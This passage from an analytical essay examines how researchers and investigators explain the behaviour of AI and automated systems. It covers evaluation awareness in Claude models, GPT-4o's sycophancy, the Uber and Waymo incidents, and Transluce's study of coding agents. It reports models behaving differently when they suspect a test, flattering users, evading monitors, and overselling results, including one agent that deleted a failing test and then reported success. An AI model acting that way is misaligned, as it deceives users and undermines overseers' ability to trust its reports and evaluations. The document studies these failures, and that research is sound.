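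Steering can test whether such a signal affects behaviour. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found features that had grown during training, which they named "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". They suppressed these features and repeated their tests. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

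The second range is a better estimate of real behaviour than the original zero if suppression only removes the suspicion of a test, but that condition is doubtful. A model that has lost its sense that something is fake or suspicious may also become more willing to go along with a suspicious request, whether or not it suspects a test. The misbehaviour could also result from unnatural activations, which are a risk with any strong steering.

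Steering can change a model's behaviour simply by disturbing it, so researchers usually also steer in random directions with the same strength and compare the results. Nayan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B. Steering the model towards "deployment" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and steering it towards "evaluation" raised it by the same amount. The random directions reproduced neither effect, so disturbance alone does not explain the result.

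A random direction is a weak control, however, because most random directions don't correspond to any meaningful feature. A stronger control would be to apply the same steering during ordinary work, when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehaviour rose there too, the steering must have some effect besides removing suspicion. Researchers could also suppress other meaningful features, such as caution or formality, and measure how much misbehaviour results in each case.

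The two steering results also conflict. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when it recognised tests less, while steering Llama towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed more often. The models differ greatly in size and training, and the tests were different. The direction labelled "evaluation" in Llama may partly represent the assumption that the model is in an exercise where it should follow instructions. Reducing awareness as if it were a single quantity could therefore suppress two opposing assumptions at once.

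### Reading test awareness from activations

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak, or that the awareness was present but unconnected to anything Claude did. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

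cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures say more than a count of remarks does, because they are meant to leave out awareness that had no consequences.

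cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The gap is a serious one. Suppose an audit of 100 transcripts finds misconduct in two, and awareness shaped a choice in 43. Those numbers are compatible with very different models:

| What awareness did in the 43 transcripts | Misconduct without it |
|---|---|
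| Prevented misconduct in all of them | 45 of 100 |
| Changed only harmless details | 2 of 100 |
| Caused both cases of misconduct | 0 of 100 |

The first row assumes that the two observed cases were among the other 57 transcripts. Nothing in the 43% favours one row over another.

The link between test awareness and a model's choice is uncertain, because activation readers in the CHIVE experiments almost never stated that one thing caused another. A judge who finds test awareness mentioned next to a decision has to infer the connection, and may do so too readily. The rise from 32% to 43% is informative if this bias stayed constant across models, but a model could also score higher because its activations are easier to describe.

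Anthropic could get the missing numbers by taking the transcripts that scored 6 or more, returning to the point just before the choice, and sampling the continuation many times with and without the signs of a test. The difference in misconduct would show the direction and size of the effect without relying on a judge's reading of the activations. The experiment would need edits that remove the signs of a test without changing the decision the model faces. cheema's preferred goal is evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it assumes it is being tested, which would make recognising a test harmless. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the same goal.

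### Replaying real conversations

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists suppression as one remedy, alongside limiting what models learn about evaluations in training and making tests resemble deployment. Replaying past conversations makes a test resemble deployment about as closely as possible, because most of the test comes from real use.

Williams and colleagues measured how often models in their replays identified the conversation as an evaluation and how often their reasoning contained metagaming. Both rates were close to those in production, while the rates in traditional evaluations were not. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations also draw on production traffic and largely avoid the problem, so the contrast is mainly with purpose-written tests.

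A replay should show signs of awareness at the same rate as real use, and that rate is not zero. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had people review possible cases of metagaming in samples of real traffic. The reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with the coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The two rates are not comparable because the samples came from different models. Reviewers can also confirm only what a model writes down. A replay with no signs of awareness would differ from real use, but at these rates the difference would hardly matter.

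This makes a low forecast from replayed conversations more credible than the same number from an artificial test, at least for common kinds of misbehaviour. It adds much less credibility to forecasts about rare, high-stakes decisions. Past traffic contains few real opportunities to sabotage safety research, so testers have to invent them, and invented tasks of this kind revealed that the UK institute's scenarios were tests. Testers could place such an opportunity late in a long record of real, ordinary work. This would make the environment convincing, but the request would still stand out from everything before it.

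## How failures of deployed systems were explained

When a system fails in ordinary use, investigators know what it did and have to work out why, often from an event they cannot repeat exactly. They don't have to ask whether the test was realistic. They may have logs, design documents, training records, results of repeat tests and, in principle, activations.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

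Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied on the operator to make up for its errors. The company worried particularly about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for a hazard that didn't exist. On the night of the crash, the car was completing its second loop of an established test route, and the software reported no sensor or system failures.

Uber gave the investigators the car's logs and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the car did not simply fail to see her. The log shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

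| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
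| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The predictions were so poor because of the software's design. Each time the classification changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. As the woman walked across the road, the software therefore kept switching between predicting that she would stay where she was and predicting that she would move along the road.

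WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes investigators as finding that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. According to the more precise final report, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from their observed speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman the SUV hit as a pedestrian.

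At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software first determined that it could no longer steer around the pedestrian. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and in such cases a rule called action suppression held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or find another path, or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her.

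After the delay, the car could not avoid the crash within its braking limit. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in this situation, rather than brake as hard as possible to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

The logged speeds allow a rough check of how much each of these choices mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up. At 1.2 seconds, it had only about 22 metres left. If it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The wrong predictions therefore did more harm than the one-second delay, because removing the delay would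 have helped little unless Uber had also allowed the brakes to act faster.

The log also shows that the car slowed from about 44 to 40 mph in the last two seconds because it had begun to slow down for a right turn on its planned route. To a bystander, this would look like a reaction to the woman.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. These findings are compatible with the account of the software, because they explain why nobody prevented the crash when the software failed.

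The log records each label the classifier produced but not the features of the lidar (laser) data that led to it, so it does not explain why the classifications kept changing. An investigator with the software could remove the bicycle from the recorded data and run the classifier again to see how this affects the labels. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, which reduces the harm from unstable labels but does not explain them.

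### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that OpenAI ran before the release. Results from the offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They mostly described a change in tone and did not name sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI released the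 update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The explanation for the sycophancy came mainly from training records. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

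Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, so changing the weights alone can make training favour flattery.

This also explains why the trial with users was a poor safeguard. It measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, training will make the model more agreeable, and this will appear as an improvement in the trial. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected the bias.

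There is strong evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, since the previous version was more balanced, but much weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately and found them beneficial, and its early assessment was only that they may have caused the problem in combination. They included the new reward signal, fresher data and a different way of using the model's memory of the user. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

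A developer could find out which change caused the sycophancy by training several copies of the model, each with one change left out, and measuring sycophancy in each. Detecting interactions between three suspected changes would require training all eight combinations. OpenAI's account includes no such experiment, but it does report that changing the model's standing instructions the night before the rollback reduced much of the harm. The behaviour therefore depended on the context as well as the weights, but this doesn't explain how training produced it.

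OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave only one cause for the model's flattery, too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) criticised the statement as "relatively thin" and compared OpenAI's later, longer account to a good report on a service outage. Until that account appeared, people outside the company could show that the model flattered them but could only guess at the role of the reward signals.

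### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it near children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, learned of this from a media report. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) opened the agency's investigation in October and notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July.

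Waymo's low crash rates didn't reveal this problem, because a car that passes a bus illegally without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its explanation, published in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves an existing feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo introduced the new method in a release dated 20 August and deployed it widely in mid-September. With this method, the software could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on.

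As with GPT-4o, a change made for other reasons had altered the balance between existing parts of the system. Waymo gave a more specific account, naming the release and the steps that led to the error. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after validation it describes as successful. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations.

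The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, counts 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the updates, since Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November.

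According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, Waymo and the district then tried a repeat test in a parking lot in early December, using two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers, which the district supplied. Such a test could show whether the cars recognise various buses and signals, but it would be less likely to reproduce the traffic that might make a car classify itself as blocking a bus.

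In January 2026, two months after the fix, Waymo cars passed Austin school buses again. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote employee in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

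On video from the bus, this incident would look much like the ones that led to the recall, because the car stops, waits and then drives on too soon. The record of the remote conversation points to a different cause, and better prediction of other road users would not have prevented the incident. The employee's answer had become part of the context c in the notation y = f(θ, c, x). The preliminary findings do not explain why the employee gave the wrong answer, or why the car relied on it when the lights and stop arms were in view.

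Other videos suggest more than one cause. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, some cars stop briefly and then drive around the bus, as Waymo's explanation would predict. Others drive past the first stop arm before stopping abruptly beside the bus, possibly because they recognised the signals late. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports a count that starts with the first week of classes in August. Any passes before the widespread release in mid-September would probably need another explanation.

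Regulators are still investigating. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete, and that NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. The illegal passes continued, but NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

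Most incidents came after the fix, but the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so incidents may not have become more frequent. If the fix had halved the monthly rate and NHTSA had then counted incidents over eight months of school, two thirds of all incidents would still have come after the fix. To calculate a rate, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars meet stopped school buses, and it has asked Waymo for this number.

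The request, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), also shows what a regulator considers necessary to explain such behaviour. NHTSA asks for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation, matched with the path the car was planning and the paths it predicted for other road users. It also asks for Waymo's test results, related design changes since March 2020, and an explanation of the software's decision in each case. Where the video and paths don't make a decision clear, Waymo must supply more information about the car's perception and planning.

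### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions

Accident investigations begin with a known failure and look for its cause, whereas the research organisation Transluce searched ordinary use for failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on about 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The agents were doing real work, so the researchers did not have to worry that an artificial test had changed how the agents behaved.

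They looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. "Overselling success" covers false or overconfident reports, such as a claim that an unfinished task is done. "Monitor evasion" means weakening the monitoring or review of the agent's work without the user's permission.

A language model checked each transcript against detailed rules. Claude Fable drafted the rules from a short description and annotated examples, and the researchers reviewed and rewrote them where necessary. For each session, the checking model recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was difficult, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be blatant and persistent, show malicious intent, or have significant consequences. The researchers took particular care to avoid false alarms among severe cases.

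| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore comes entirely from SWE-chat, and each rate falls to about 1.1% when the two collections are combined. The difference between the collections is too large to be due to chance. If none of Transluce's 3,671 sessions contained severe monitor evasion, the 3/n bound puts the rate there below about 0.08%, less than a twentieth of the rate in SWE-chat.

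The transcripts do not show what caused this difference. The two groups of users may have chosen different models, set different tasks, given clearer instructions or supervised their agents more closely. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random part of the data. A model that people use for harder tasks could overstate its success more often than the others, even if it would be more honest than they are on the same task.

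One transcript shows how much such records can explain about a single case. An agent had to convert a set of software tests, and it deleted one that it could not get to work. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so the agent had not simply overlooked it, but it then told the user that the tests had been converted. Training might have rewarded the agent for reporting success, or the agent might have turned the headings of its plan into a list of achievements without checking them.

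To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could restart the agent just before its final report and have it write the report many times, with and without the headings. If the false claim disappeared when the headings were removed, the second explanation would become more likely. This test is fairly easy to run because the agent has finished using its tools by that point.

### Which failures get explained

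People investigate failures that somebody notices. The Tempe crash killed a pedestrian, and many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded the Waymo cars' violations. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the autonomous vehicle safety expert Koopman expects that many more incidents have gone unrecorded where buses have no such cameras. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district, where Waymo also operates, had no documented violations. The cars may behave better there, or their violations may have gone unrecorded.

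Failures like these show that a system can do well in tests and still have serious faults, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers would also need to count the releases that passed similar tests and caused no trouble. Transluce's method avoids part of this problem because it checks every session in a collection, but its figures still depend on who contributed sessions and what the checking model can detect.

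Hindsight can also mislead investigators. Once they know that a car hit someone, any unusual design choice that preceded the crash can look like the cause. Uber's cars may have reclassified thousands of objects without harm, and someone would have to count those cases to know how dangerous the rule about earlier positions was. Investigators can test an explanation better by checking whether it predicts something new. Waymo's explanation implied that one kind of illegal pass would stop after the fix. To check this, investigators have to sort the later incidents by cause rather than just count all illegal passes.

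The companies also control most of the evidence. The NTSB examined Uber's logs itself, but Waymo wrote the causal explanation in its recall report, and the account of GPT-4o's training comes from OpenAI alone. NHTSA can demand records and fine a company that refuses, but the public may still not see those records. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA marked the total number of school bus incidents as confidential. In the public copy of Waymo's answers to a separate inquiry, about a crash that injured a child near a school, the spaces under some questions are blank. The NTSB's final report on the Austin incidents should be more independent, but Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

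### What each kind of access contributed

Outside-the-box access supplied most of the explanations. Uber's logs and design records linked the changing labels to the late braking, and Waymo's release history linked the illegal passes to a particular update. OpenAI's training records pointed to the new reward signal as a possible cause. Observing the systems' behaviour was more useful for detecting problems. Bus cameras recorded the illegal passes, and a few people who talked to GPT-4o sensed a problem that the formal tests had missed.

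None of the three explanations relied on activations. For the cars, this is partly because engineers had divided the software into parts with named outputs, such as an object's class or predicted path. The logs already contained the kind of labelled intermediate values that interpretability researchers try to extract from a neural network. An end-to-end driving network might turn camera images into steering commands without such labels, leaving investigators of a similar crash much less to read in the log.

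GPT-4o's replies have no comparable log of intermediate steps, and the explanation of its behaviour is the least certain of the three. A researcher with the weights of the old and new versions could run both on the same conversations and test whether some internal feature makes the new one more flattering. That might show how the model produces flattery, and it could help OpenAI detect the same change in a later version. It would not show which reward signal had strengthened the feature, because the final weights contain no record of what each signal contributed. OpenAI would have to retrain the model with different signals to find that out.
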